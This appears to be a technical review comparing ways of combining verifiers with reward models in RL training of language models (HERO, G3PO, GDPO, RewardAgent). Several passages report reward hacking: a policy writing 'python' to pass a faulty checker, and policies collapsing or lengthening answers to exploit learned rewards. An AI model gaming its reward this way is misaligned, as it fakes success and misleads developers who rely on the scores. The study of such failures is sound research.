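In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained with PPO, using a verifier that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for any other. In one ablation, they added a general reward model's score to these points and trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, at six strengths of the KL penalty. Training with the verifier's points alone gave better results on GSM8K. Adding the scores made the results noisier, especially the average over all their benchmarks.

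The comparison did not include training with the reward model alone, and GSM8K counts only correct final answers, so clearer explanations would not have raised the score. The reward model was still useful in another role, since training went best when PPO's extra network, which predicts the expected reward, started from the reward model's parameters.

This reward model learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated the answers. For Tülu 3's own preference data, GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The ablation therefore added an AI judge's general preferences to an answer check, without using human feedback directly.

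Alibaba's Qwen team had already found a way to add a reward model without letting it overrule the check. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, used the reward

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

where $r_m$ is the reward model's score and $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the first term between 0 and 1, so correct answers earn between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0.

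This gives correct answers higher rewards than wrong ones, but it doesn't ensure that every correct answer becomes more likely. For example, suppose the reward model scores two correct answers +4 and −4, and a wrong one +4. Their rewards are 0.88, 0.12 and −0.12, with a mean of 0.29. The second answer is correct, but its reward is below the mean, so GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.41 and makes it less likely.

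The Qwen team also trained its reward model to score correct answers above wrong ones, using six answers to each of 618,000 problems and checking the final results. For reinforcement learning, they kept only problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts. This selection alone removes most groups in which every answer gets the same verdict. Yang and colleagues evaluated the finished models but did not measure what each reward contributed.

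### How often checkers and reward models are wrong

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) introduced HERO in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They first measured the errors of each kind of signal, using three models' answers to 250 problems that are difficult or have awkward answer formats. Recall is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. To treat the reward model as a checker, they accepted every answer it scored above a chosen threshold.

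| Checker | Recall | Precision | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule checker | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| math_verify, version in the verl training library | 68.4% | 100% | 0% | 83.7% |
| math_verify, standalone library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
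| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

These figures imply that about 387 of the 750 answers were correct. The strict checker accepted about 39 of them and one wrong answer. It rejected "f(x) = 2x" when the model had boxed it. The reward model with the lowest threshold accepted about 355 correct answers and 168 wrong ones.

The best rule checker was more accurate overall than the reward model at any threshold, so the argument for adding the reward model depends on the correct answers that rules miss. HERO did not train with the strict checker. The paper's results tables list the version with 68.4% recall as the one used, although parts of the text suggest it was the standalone library.

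Rule checkers usually do better than they did here, where the researchers chose problems partly for causing false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports average recall of 86% to 93% on mathematics, with precision of at least 99%, but recall of only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Recall also depends heavily on configuration. In one audit, four set-ups of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers written in different ways.

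### HERO's two bands

HERO, short for hybrid ensemble reward optimization, sorts each group of answers by the checker's verdict and then rescales the reward model's scores among the answers with the same verdict:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if the check fails}\\[2ex] 1-\beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

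Here $r$ is an answer's reward-model score, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among answers with the same verdict, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the widths of the two bands. Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for both on easy-to-verify problems and 0.1 on the rest.

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$ and invented scores for five answers, the rewards and the GRPO advantages are:

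| Answer | Check | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage, checker only | Advantage, reward model only | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 6 | 1.05 | +1.22 | +0.94 | +1.32 |
| B | pass | 2 | 0.95 | +1.22 | −0.17 | +1.12 |
| C | fail | 7 | 0.05 | −0.82 | +1.22 | −0.71 |
| D | fail | 1 | −0.01 | −0.82 | −0.44 | −0.83 |
| E | fail | −3 | −0.05 | −0.82 | −1.55 | −0.91 |

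The reward model alone would score C highest. Under HERO, C stays below both accepted answers, which is the right order if C is wrong. But C could be a correct answer in a format that the checker doesn't recognise. In that case HERO reduces the effect of the checker's mistake only slightly, and training still makes C less likely.

The reward model has far more influence when every answer gets the same verdict. If all five had failed, their HERO rewards would lie between −0.05 and +0.05, but GRPO would divide by their small standard deviation. The advantages would then match the reward-model-only column, with +1.22 for C, however narrow the band. In such groups HERO is ordinary reward-model training, unless the algorithm leaves out the division, as some GRPO variants do.

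*VeriGate* (2026) gives the chance that all answers in a group get the same verdict as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate and $G$ the group size. With groups of eight, as in HERO's main runs, a policy that answers correctly 60% of the time has a 1.7% chance of this if the checker accepts every correct answer. If the checker accepts only a tenth of them, the pass rate drops to 6% and the chance rises to 61%. HERO therefore depends entirely on the reward model much more often when the checker misses most correct answers.

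### A prompt weight that may cancel out

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, since Tao and colleagues regard these as harder and more informative:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(s-\bar s)}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores for the prompt, $\bar s$ is its running average and $k$ sets how sharply the weight changes. The main text puts the weight between 0.5 and 2, and the appendix between 0.4 and 3.

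The paper calls this "advantage reweighting", but its equation multiplies the rewards by $w$. All answers to a prompt share the same weight, so under standard GRPO it cancels:

$$\frac{w r_i - w\,\mathrm{mean}(r)}{w\,\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

A KL penalty could have made the reward scale matter in some algorithms, but the main runs did not use one. Gupta and Joshi describe the same problem in methods that correct for noisy verifiers. These methods work only if developers apply the correction after group normalisation.

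Even so, the version with the weight scores higher in the ablation, by 1.2 points on easy-to-verify tests and by 3.8 points (about ten of 250 problems) on a hard-to-verify one. Either the code weights the advantages, or it skips the division, or the difference is due to chance.

### Results of the four arms

The main experiment has all four arms of the ablation. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own correct solutions. From that starting point, they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 problems, using the reward model, the checker or HERO. The problems were easy to verify, hard to verify or an even mixture. The scores are average percentages of correct answers:

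| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
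| Mixed | Checker | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

When trained on easy-to-verify problems, HERO beat the better of the two single signals by 3.7 points on easy-to-verify tests and 9.2 points on hard-to-verify ones, so the signals were complementary in this experiment. A rule checker scored the easy-to-verify tests, which favours models trained with a rule checker. GPT-4o scored the hard-to-verify tests by comparing each answer with the reference, so the larger gain was also measured more independently.

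HERO's advantage over the reward model alone was smaller with hard-to-verify training problems, at 1.7 and 2.8 points. This fits the analysis of uniform groups. The researchers had selected these problems because generated solutions failed the check, so many groups probably contained only rejected answers, and in those groups HERO trained on the reward model's ranking. Training with the checker alone slightly lowered the model's score on the easy tests, to 47.4. The paper's discussion reports 47.4 as a hard-test result, but its table gives 54.2 for those tests.

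HERO also improved a second model, OctoThinker-8B, but less consistently. After training on easy-to-verify problems, the model scored 40.1 on the easy tests with HERO, compared with 38.1 with the reward model alone and 37.6 with the checker alone. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard tests, it scored 28.4 with HERO, lower than with either signal alone. The Qwen model had scored 73.2 on the same test with HERO and 61.0 with the checker alone, so the size of that gain may be specific to the model or the run.

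The table's results are uncertain for other reasons. The reward-model rows for hard and mixed training problems match to the decimal on all four easy tests, which suggests a copying error. The researchers averaged the easy-test scores over eight seeds, but the seeds appear to be repeated samples from one trained model rather than repeated training runs. HERO also had more settings to tune than either signal alone, and the paper compares HERO's band widths on the test tasks.

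### Where the gain came from

Several further runs changed one part of the reward while training on easy-to-verify problems. The paper labels the second column of its ablation tables "hard-to-verify", but HERO's entry there is its HardVerify-Math score, so the single-signal rows below also report scores on that test.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 56.4 | 57.2 |
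| Checker | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, best of three weights | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Graded scores for rejected answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| HERO without the prompt weight | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |

Even with the best of its three weights, the weighted sum beat the checker alone by only 0.4 points on each test. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the reward model's scores for the weighted sum, and the thresholds in the error table show that these scores range over several points. The reward model may therefore have had most of the influence even when the checker's weight was 0.9. Standardising both signals first might have worked better. *G3PO*, which gives the verifier strict priority, also found little or no gain from naive sums under GRPO.

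Most of HERO's gain came from grading the rejected answers. The reward model may have given higher scores to partly correct reasoning, or to correct answers that the checker had rejected. It may also have helped simply by producing an update in groups where the checker gives none. The researchers could have tested this last explanation by keeping the bands and replacing the reward model's scores with random numbers. That control matters because random rewards have improved some Qwen models at mathematics. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised the score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

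A larger reward model made almost no difference. With the 72-billion-parameter version, HERO solved only four or five fewer problems on HardVerify-Math. This suggests that, within HERO's bands, the reward model's accuracy matters less than how HERO uses its scores.

A better pass-or-fail verifier could produce part of the same gain. When Tao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to mark answers right or wrong during training, the policy scored 62.5 on the hard tests. That was 5.4 points higher than with the rule checker, compared with HERO's lead of 9.2 points. With mixed training problems, the prompted verifier reached 63.3 and HERO 64.1. But on the easy tests, when training on easy-to-verify problems, the prompted verifier only matched the rule checker and trailed HERO by nearly four points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that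 a strong model-based verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to check.

Training with the reward model for too long without the checker made the policy much less accurate on hard-to-verify problems. The average reward-model score rose from below 5 to more than 30 within 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to below 20%. By step 150, accuracy was near zero. On easy-to-verify problems, it stayed near 80%. The objective had no KL penalty or other term to limit how far the policy could drift. The reward-model arm in the results table scored 79.6% on the same test, so that result presumably came from an earlier stopping point or a different run.

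### What the reward model had learned

HERO's reward model came from *AceMath* (2024), which had 14 language models answer about 350,000 problems, four times each. A program marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with GPT-4o-mini's answer. The reward model then learned to score right answers above wrong ones, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The same loss is used to learn from human preferences, but here no people compared the solutions.

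HERO therefore combines an answer check with a reward model whose graded score estimates the result of such a check. The two probably share some errors. If the program rejected a correct answer because of its format, the reward model learned from a false label. AceMath reduced this risk by taking its wrong examples from answers that another reward model had also scored low.

This training doesn't teach the reward model which of two correct solutions is clearer or more elegant, yet HERO uses its scores to rank correct solutions against one another. Tao and colleagues support the ranking with a test of how often the reward model scores an accepted answer above a rejected one. The median across groups was 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the checker has already separated those answers, and the test doesn't measure how well the reward model ranks answers with the same verdict,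 which is what HERO needs.

HERO's results are good evidence that a graded estimate of correctness can add to a strict check, but like the earlier results from Tülu 3 and Qwen, they are not evidence about human feedback. A general preference model might do worse in the same role. *AceMath* tested reward models by having them choose the best of eight solutions. Two Skywork models, whose family learned mostly from AI-labelled preferences, scored 62.3% and 62.8%, compared with 65.0% for picking the most common answer and 67.4% for AceMath's 7-billion-parameter reward model.

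Human preferences could still be useful in HERO's upper band, where every answer has passed the check and readers can concentrate on the explanation. A direct test would be to train a reward model on people's choices between correct solutions, use it only within that band, and have other people judge the results, because accuracy would miss most of what such a reward might improve.

### Verifier errors during training

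Gupta and Joshi give a simple formula for what checker errors do to the reward. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are otherwise random, the expected reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the first term, so errors shrink the signal by the factor in brackets. For the checkers in HERO's error table, this factor is recall minus the share of wrong answers accepted. It comes to 0.68 for the best rule checker, 0.45 for the reward model at its lowest threshold and 0.10 for the strict checker.

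Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training Qwen3-8B to write code and corrupting the test results. When they reversed the results for whole groups of answers, error rates of up to 20% lowered the late-training score of 89.0 by less than one point, though the 95% interval at 20% extends to a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing a whole group flips every advantage, so with an error rate $p$ the average update shrinks to $1-2p$ of its usual size but keeps its direction. Errors in individual answers did more harm, lowering the best score from 90.0 to 86.4 at a rate of 10%.

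Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write the word instead of solving the problem, and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. A reward model's mistakes are often like this because they depend on features of the text, so the reward model is riskier than its average accuracy suggests, as the collapse on hard-to-verify problems showed.

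HERO's bands limit this risk in mixed groups, where a wrong answer can never earn more than $\alpha$, but not in groups where every answer fails. *VeriGate* warns that replacing the verifier's reward with a learned score invites over-optimisation, and HERO makes that replacement in uniform groups. This may still be safe if such groups are rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, only when every answer had failed. This avoided the exploitation seen when that model supplied the whole reward.

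TinyV, also in the survey, corrects false rejections directly by using a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%. Comparing HERO with TinyV using equal compute would help separate two possible sources of HERO's gain: grading wrong answers and crediting correct ones that the checker had rejected.

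## G3PO: ranking by correctness first and reward-model score second

HERO keeps the reward model's scores within a narrow band around each of the verifier's two verdicts. G3PO, which researchers at IBM Research and Dublin City University released in 2026, uses only the order of the scores. It ranks the answers to a prompt by the verifier's verdict, breaks ties with the score from a process reward model, and trains on each answer's rank.

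The mathematics experiments compare several ways of combining correctness with the reward-model score. G3PO averaged 42.1%, against 37.5% for adding the two rewards. The researchers attribute the improvement to giving the verifier strict priority, but their formulas suggest that using ranks mattered more.

### Summing before normalising

GRPO needs one reward per answer, so developers with several rewards usually add them before computing advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide differences between answers. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and the first answer fails both. If the second passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (with the sample version, which divides by $G-1$), and the second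 answer gets the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that the problem extends to continuous rewards, where all combinations with the same weighted total give an answer the same advantage if the rest of the group is fixed.

GDPO, like MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

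A final step, which MO-GRPO lacks, rescales these sums across the whole batch so that using more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the example, the advantages are now ±0.71 when the answers differ on one test and ±1.41 when they differ on both.

GDPO still fails to separate some answers that pass different tests. Suppose two of three answers pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. Under Liu and colleagues' own formula, the normalised rewards for the two tests are exact opposites, so they cancel and every advantage is zero, although the paper says GDPO would separate these answers. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can interfere with each other.

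Liu and colleagues tested GDPO only with automatic rewards. On a tool-use task, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. On a mathematics task, the model received one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. It learned the easier length reward first, and halving that reward's weight made little difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, which is some independent support for putting correctness first. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

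### Ranks instead of scores

A reward model trained on pairs learns which of two outputs is better, and the gaps between its scores are less reliable. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, therefore replace GRPO's advantage with one based on rank alone. If $\rho(i)$ is the rank of answer $i$, from 1 for the best to $G$ for the worst, then

$$A_i = 2-\big(\rho(i)-1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}$$

The best answer always gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. Scores of 9, 3, 2.9 and 2.8 give advantages of +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, the same as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would.

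Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with each method and used GPT-5 to compare the models' outputs at matching training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the step and the sampling temperature. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight answers per prompt, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, and the GOPO policies moved away from the starting model faster. The comparison matched policies by training step rather than by KL divergence, so it doesn't separate the benefit of using ranks from the benefit of moving further from the starting model.

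### A group of six

G3PO applies GOPO's formula to a ranking based on both correctness and the process score. Every answer that passes the check ranks above every answer that fails, and the process score decides the order within each group. Answers that tie on both signals share the average of the ranks they occupy, so they get the same advantage, whereas GOPO's original formula gives tied answers different advantages.

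The table uses invented scores. The GDPO column leaves out the batch step, which doesn't change the order, and the process-ranks column also averages ties.

| Answer | Check | Process score | Process ranks only | GDPO | GRPO, equal sum | GRPO, 0.8 weight on check | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.90 | +1.2 | +2.26 | +1.56 | +1.19 | +2.0 |
| B | pass | 0.30 | −0.8 | +0.24 | +0.49 | +0.89 | +0.8 |
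| C | pass | 0.30 | −0.8 | +0.24 | +0.49 | +0.89 | +0.8 |
| D | fail | 0.95 | +2.0 | +0.43 | −0.13 | −0.79 | −0.4 |
| E | fail | 0.50 | +0.4 | −1.08 | −0.94 | −1.01 | −1.2 |
| F | fail | 0.20 | −2.0 | −2.09 | −1.47 | −1.16 | −2.0 |

Under G3PO, A ranks first and gets an advantage of +2. B and C tie for second and third place, so each has a rank of 2.5 and an advantage of $2 - 1.5 \times 4/5 = 0.8$. D has the highest process score but failed the check, so it ranks fourth and gets −0.4. Ranking by process score alone would put D first and make B and C less likely. GDPO also places D above B and C and makes D more likely.

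G3PO's ranking is only as reliable as the verifier. If D were a correct answer that the verifier had wrongly rejected, G3PO would still rank it below every accepted answer, and *G3PO* lists this as a limitation. How much D loses also depends on the spacing. In this group, D loses more under the sum that gives the verifier's result a weight of 0.8 than under G3PO, and less under the equally weighted sum.

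Ranking can also make correct answers less likely, as the Qwen team's reward could. If seven of eight answers pass, the three passing answers with the lowest process scores get negative advantages, down to −1.43. This is useful only if the process reward model ranks correct solutions well.

### The mathematics ablation

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for one pass through a standard set of competition problems, with eight answers per problem. They then measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks, sampling 32 answers per question.

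| Signal | Rule for the advantage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 28.0% |
| Verifier | GRPO | 37.4% |
| Process reward model | GRPO | 36.4% |
| Verifier | Ranks (GOPO) | 36.0% |
| Process reward model | Ranks (GOPO) | 37.1% |
| Both, 0.2 weight on verifier | GRPO | 36.0% |
| Both, equal sum | GRPO | 37.5% |
| Both, 0.8 weight on verifier | GRPO | 39.5% |
| Both, normalised separately | GDPO | 37.6% |
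| Both, verifier first | G3PO | 42.1% |

G3PO scored 4.7 points higher than the best single-signal arm, so the signals were complementary in this experiment. The weighted sum that gave the verifier a weight of 0.8 also beat the verifier alone, by 2.1 points, while the equal sum and GDPO scored about the same as the verifier alone. A developer who tried only the equal sum would have concluded that the process reward model didn't help.

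Each arm was trained with a single seed, so differences of a point or less mean little. G3PO beat the sum with a weight of 0.8 on all seven benchmarks, by 1.5 to 4.2 points, but a lucky training run could still explain this because all seven G3PO scores come from the same trained model. In G3PO's favour, it has no weight to tune, whereas the researchers tried three weights for the sum.

The verifier-only arms also leave a gap. Without a process reward model, G3PO's averaged ranks give every correct answer the same advantage and every wrong answer the same lower one. The advantage is then

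$$A_i = \frac{2G}{G-1}\,\big(v_i-\mathrm{mean}(v_1,\dots,v_G)\big)$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Apart from a constant, this is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Nobody trained that version, so some of G3PO's gain over the verifier might have appeared without the process reward model.

### Does strict priority explain the gain?

The researchers point out that, with process scores between 0 and 1, a weighted sum ranks every correct answer above every wrong one whenever the verifier's weight exceeds 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, a correct answer earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2. The arm with that weight therefore already ranked correct answers first, and it scored 39.5%. The equal sum also ranks them first, except that a correct answer with a process score of exactly 0 ties with a wrong one that scores exactly 1.

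The equal sum, the 0.8 sum and G3PO put the answers in essentially the same order but space them differently, as the table for the group of six shows. The formulas therefore imply that G3PO's remaining 2.6 points over the 0.8 sum come from the even spacing of its ranks or from chance, not from putting correctness first, though the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. The GDPO result fits this inference, since GDPO can place wrong answers above correct ones and still did as well as the equal sum.

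Ranks did not help much with only one signal. Replacing GRPO's advantage with ranks added 0.7 points when the process reward model was used alone and subtracted 1.4 points when the verifier was used alone, where arbitrary tie-breaking may have introduced noise. Any larger benefit must therefore depend on using ranks with both signals together.

One possible reason is that ranks guarantee the process reward model some influence. In a group of eight with four correct answers, the verdict accounts for 76% of the variance in G3PO's advantages and the process scores for 24%. Under the 0.8 sum, process scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each verdict would account for only 1%. Under the equal sum they would account for 14%, but the equal sum did worse than the 0.8 sum, so more influence can't be the whole explanation.

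Another possible explanation for G3PO's higher accuracy is that its updates are steadier. GRPO gives a lone correct answer among eight an advantage of 2.65, while G3PO's advantages never exceed 2. The size of GRPO's gradient exceeded twice its median on 7% of training steps, and G3PO's never did. G3PO also ended slightly closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.016 compared with GRPO's 0.018, so its higher accuracy did not come from moving further from that model.

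Training GOPO on a sum without strict priority would test whether ranks alone explain the gain, but this experiment is missing. One such sum gives the verifier a weight of 0.2, so a wrong answer outranks a correct one if its process score is more than 0.25 higher. That sum scored 36.0% with GRPO. If GOPO raised the score to about 42%, ranks alone would explain the gain, whereas if the score stayed near 36%, the gain would depend on both ranks and strict priority. Training GOPO on the sum with a verifier weight of 0.8 would not separate the two, because it would reproduce G3PO except in its treatment of ties.

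### Medical tasks

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two medical tasks: judging whether a flaw in a clinical trial could have biased its results, and answering multiple-choice questions. They then gave the model trained on multiple-choice questions 2,242 open-ended medical questions, and Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against a rubric for each question.

| Test | Verifier (GRPO) | Process reward model (GOPO) | G3PO |
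|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias in clinical trials | 57.7% | 54.7% | 59.5% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.7% | no usable results | 65.2% |
| Open-ended questions, rubric score | 45.4% | 19.1% | 48.1% |

G3PO leads the verifier alone by 1.8 to 2.7 points, a smaller margin than in mathematics. The rubric result is the most independent of the three, because none of the models had trained on those questions or on rubric scores. On risk of bias, an earlier model trained with rule-based checks of each reasoning step scored higher still, at 60.8%.

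The medical experiments suggest that adding a process reward model through G3PO helps. None of them included a weighted sum or GDPO, so a simple sum might have helped as much.

### Training three times as long

To test for over-optimisation, the researchers continued two of the mathematics runs to three times the usual length:

| Method | Training length | Accuracy | Mean process score | Mean length in tokens |
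|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | Standard | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO on the sum | Triple | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Standard | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Triple | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

Both policies learned to write much longer answers that the process reward model scored highly, but accuracy fell by 1.6 points with the summed reward and by 0.5 with G3PO. Keeping the verifier in the reward therefore did not prevent over-optimisation under either rule.

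The researchers explain G3PO's smaller decline by saying that its process reward model can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one. That is also true of the equal sum, so the explanation is probably something else. G3PO's process score rose only half as much, so the policy had exploited the reward model less by the end of the run. Ranking may have slowed this exploitation, because an answer with an unusually high score gains nothing beyond first place. It is also unclear how much of either decline came from the process reward model rather than longer training, because there was only one seed and no verifier-only run of the same length.

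Much of the exploitation could have come from groups in which every answer passed. In these groups, the learned score determines the whole update under both the sum and G3PO, as it does in HERO. Such groups become more common as a policy improves.

Training on process scores alone can fail much faster, so a loss of 0.5 points over a triple-length run is comparatively mild. In *Stop Summation* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply at step 270 while the process reward kept rising. Checking final answers on 800 of the 8,000 training problems reduced this effect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training collapsed within 50 iterations when a conventionally trained process reward model was used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model G3PO used.

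### How the process reward models were labelled

*G3PO* describes process reward models as generally trained on human preference data and calls their scores preference signals, but neither of the two models it used fits that description.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built the mathematics reward model. A Qwen model wrote eight continuations from each step of a solution, and the team counted the step as wrong if none of them reached the known answer. A larger Qwen model then judged the steps directly, and the team kept only solutions where the two methods agreed on the location of the error. The reward model learned to classify steps as right or wrong. No humans labelled its training data, and neither humans nor AI chose between pairs of solutions.

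The medical reward model comes from *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). Its training labels came from a language model that was given each question, the correct answer and relevant medical documents, and marked every reasoning step right or wrong. Human experts labelled 180 steps only to check the language model's labels, which correlated with the experts' at 0.74 on easier questions and 0.71 on harder ones. The reward model was trained mostly on medical exam questions, so assessing bias in clinical trials was a new task for it.

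G3PO therefore combines a check of the answer with an estimate of whether the steps are correct. The estimate can catch faulty steps that an answer check misses. Zhang and colleagues found that many solutions with correct answers contained faulty steps, especially on hard problems, and their 7-billion-parameter reward model located the error in 54% of such cases. But G3PO's mathematics benchmarks count only final answers, so they can't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

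The right-or-wrong labels also weaken the case for using ranks. Choi and colleagues discard the size of the scores because a model trained on pairwise choices learns an order but not a reliable scale. A model trained to classify steps as right or wrong estimates a probability, so the size of the gap between 0.95 and 0.30 is meaningful, but G3PO treats that gap the same as one between 0.95 and 0.94.

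Human labels might have made a better process reward model. When Zhang and colleagues compared sources of training data, a model trained on about 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5 at finding the first faulty step, while one trained on 860,000 AI-judged examples scored 46.5. The released model, trained on AI labels that had passed the agreement filter, scored 73.5, but the team did not report a version that combined the filter with human labels. The human labels also marked whether steps were correct, not which solution people preferred, so G3PO has yet to be tested with the kind of signal it was designed to use.

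## Open-ended requests: preference scores with fact checks, rubrics and code

The mathematics benchmarks for HERO and G3PO grade only final answers, but many requests have no single right answer. Suppose a teacher asks for a polite reply, of at most 100 words, to a pupil who wants to know when people first landed on the Moon. A few lines of code can count the words, and an encyclopedia can confirm the date, 20 July 1969. Whether the reply is polite and suits a child is a matter of taste. A preference reward model gives one score for everything, so a warm, fluent reply with the wrong year may outscore a curt but correct one.

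Three projects have tried to score such demands separately. RewardAgent adds fact checks and code to a preference reward model. Prompt-level reward specifications combine a rubric, an overall score and code. RLBFF turns people's written feedback into yes-or-no judgements. In the first two projects, the combined signals ranked finished answers much better than a single signal did, but training on them gave less consistent gains.

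### RewardAgent: a preference score plus checks

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built RewardAgent around ArmoRM, a ready-made reward model. The reward for answer $y$ to request $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i\in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is ArmoRM's score, $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that suit the request. The researchers set every weight to 1. A language model called the router reads the request and decides whether to run the fact check, the constraint check, both or neither.

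For the fact check, a language model finds a claim on which two answers disagree, writes a search query, gathers evidence from a search engine or its own memory, and scores each answer for accuracy. This takes far fewer searches than checking every claim, but it misses errors that both answers share, such as the same wrong date. For the constraint check, a language model lists explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and writes a Python function to test each one. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The score is the share of tests that the answer passes.

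Peng and colleagues don't report how much ArmoRM's scores vary. If the scores of two answers typically differ by much less than 1, the checks determine most comparisons and ArmoRM only breaks ties, much as the process score does in G3PO.

The researchers call ArmoRM's output a human preference score but don't say who labelled its training data. AI models do the rest of the judging. GPT-4o mini runs the router and checks in one version, and Llama-3-8B and a separate coding model run them in the other.

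### What each check added

The benchmarks ask a scorer to pick the better of two answers. The RM-Bench and JudgeBench subsets include many factual errors. For IFBench, the researchers had GPT-4o write 444 pairs in which only one answer meets every constraint. In the removal tests they didn't simply delete a check. They had the language model score the answer directly instead, which shows whether the checking procedure matters or any second opinion would do. These are the results with GPT-4o mini, as percentages of correct choices:

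| Scorer | RM-Bench (chat) | JudgeBench (knowledge) | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 55.7 | 51.9 | 62.9 |
| RewardAgent | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Direct score in place of fact check | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Direct score in place of constraint check | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
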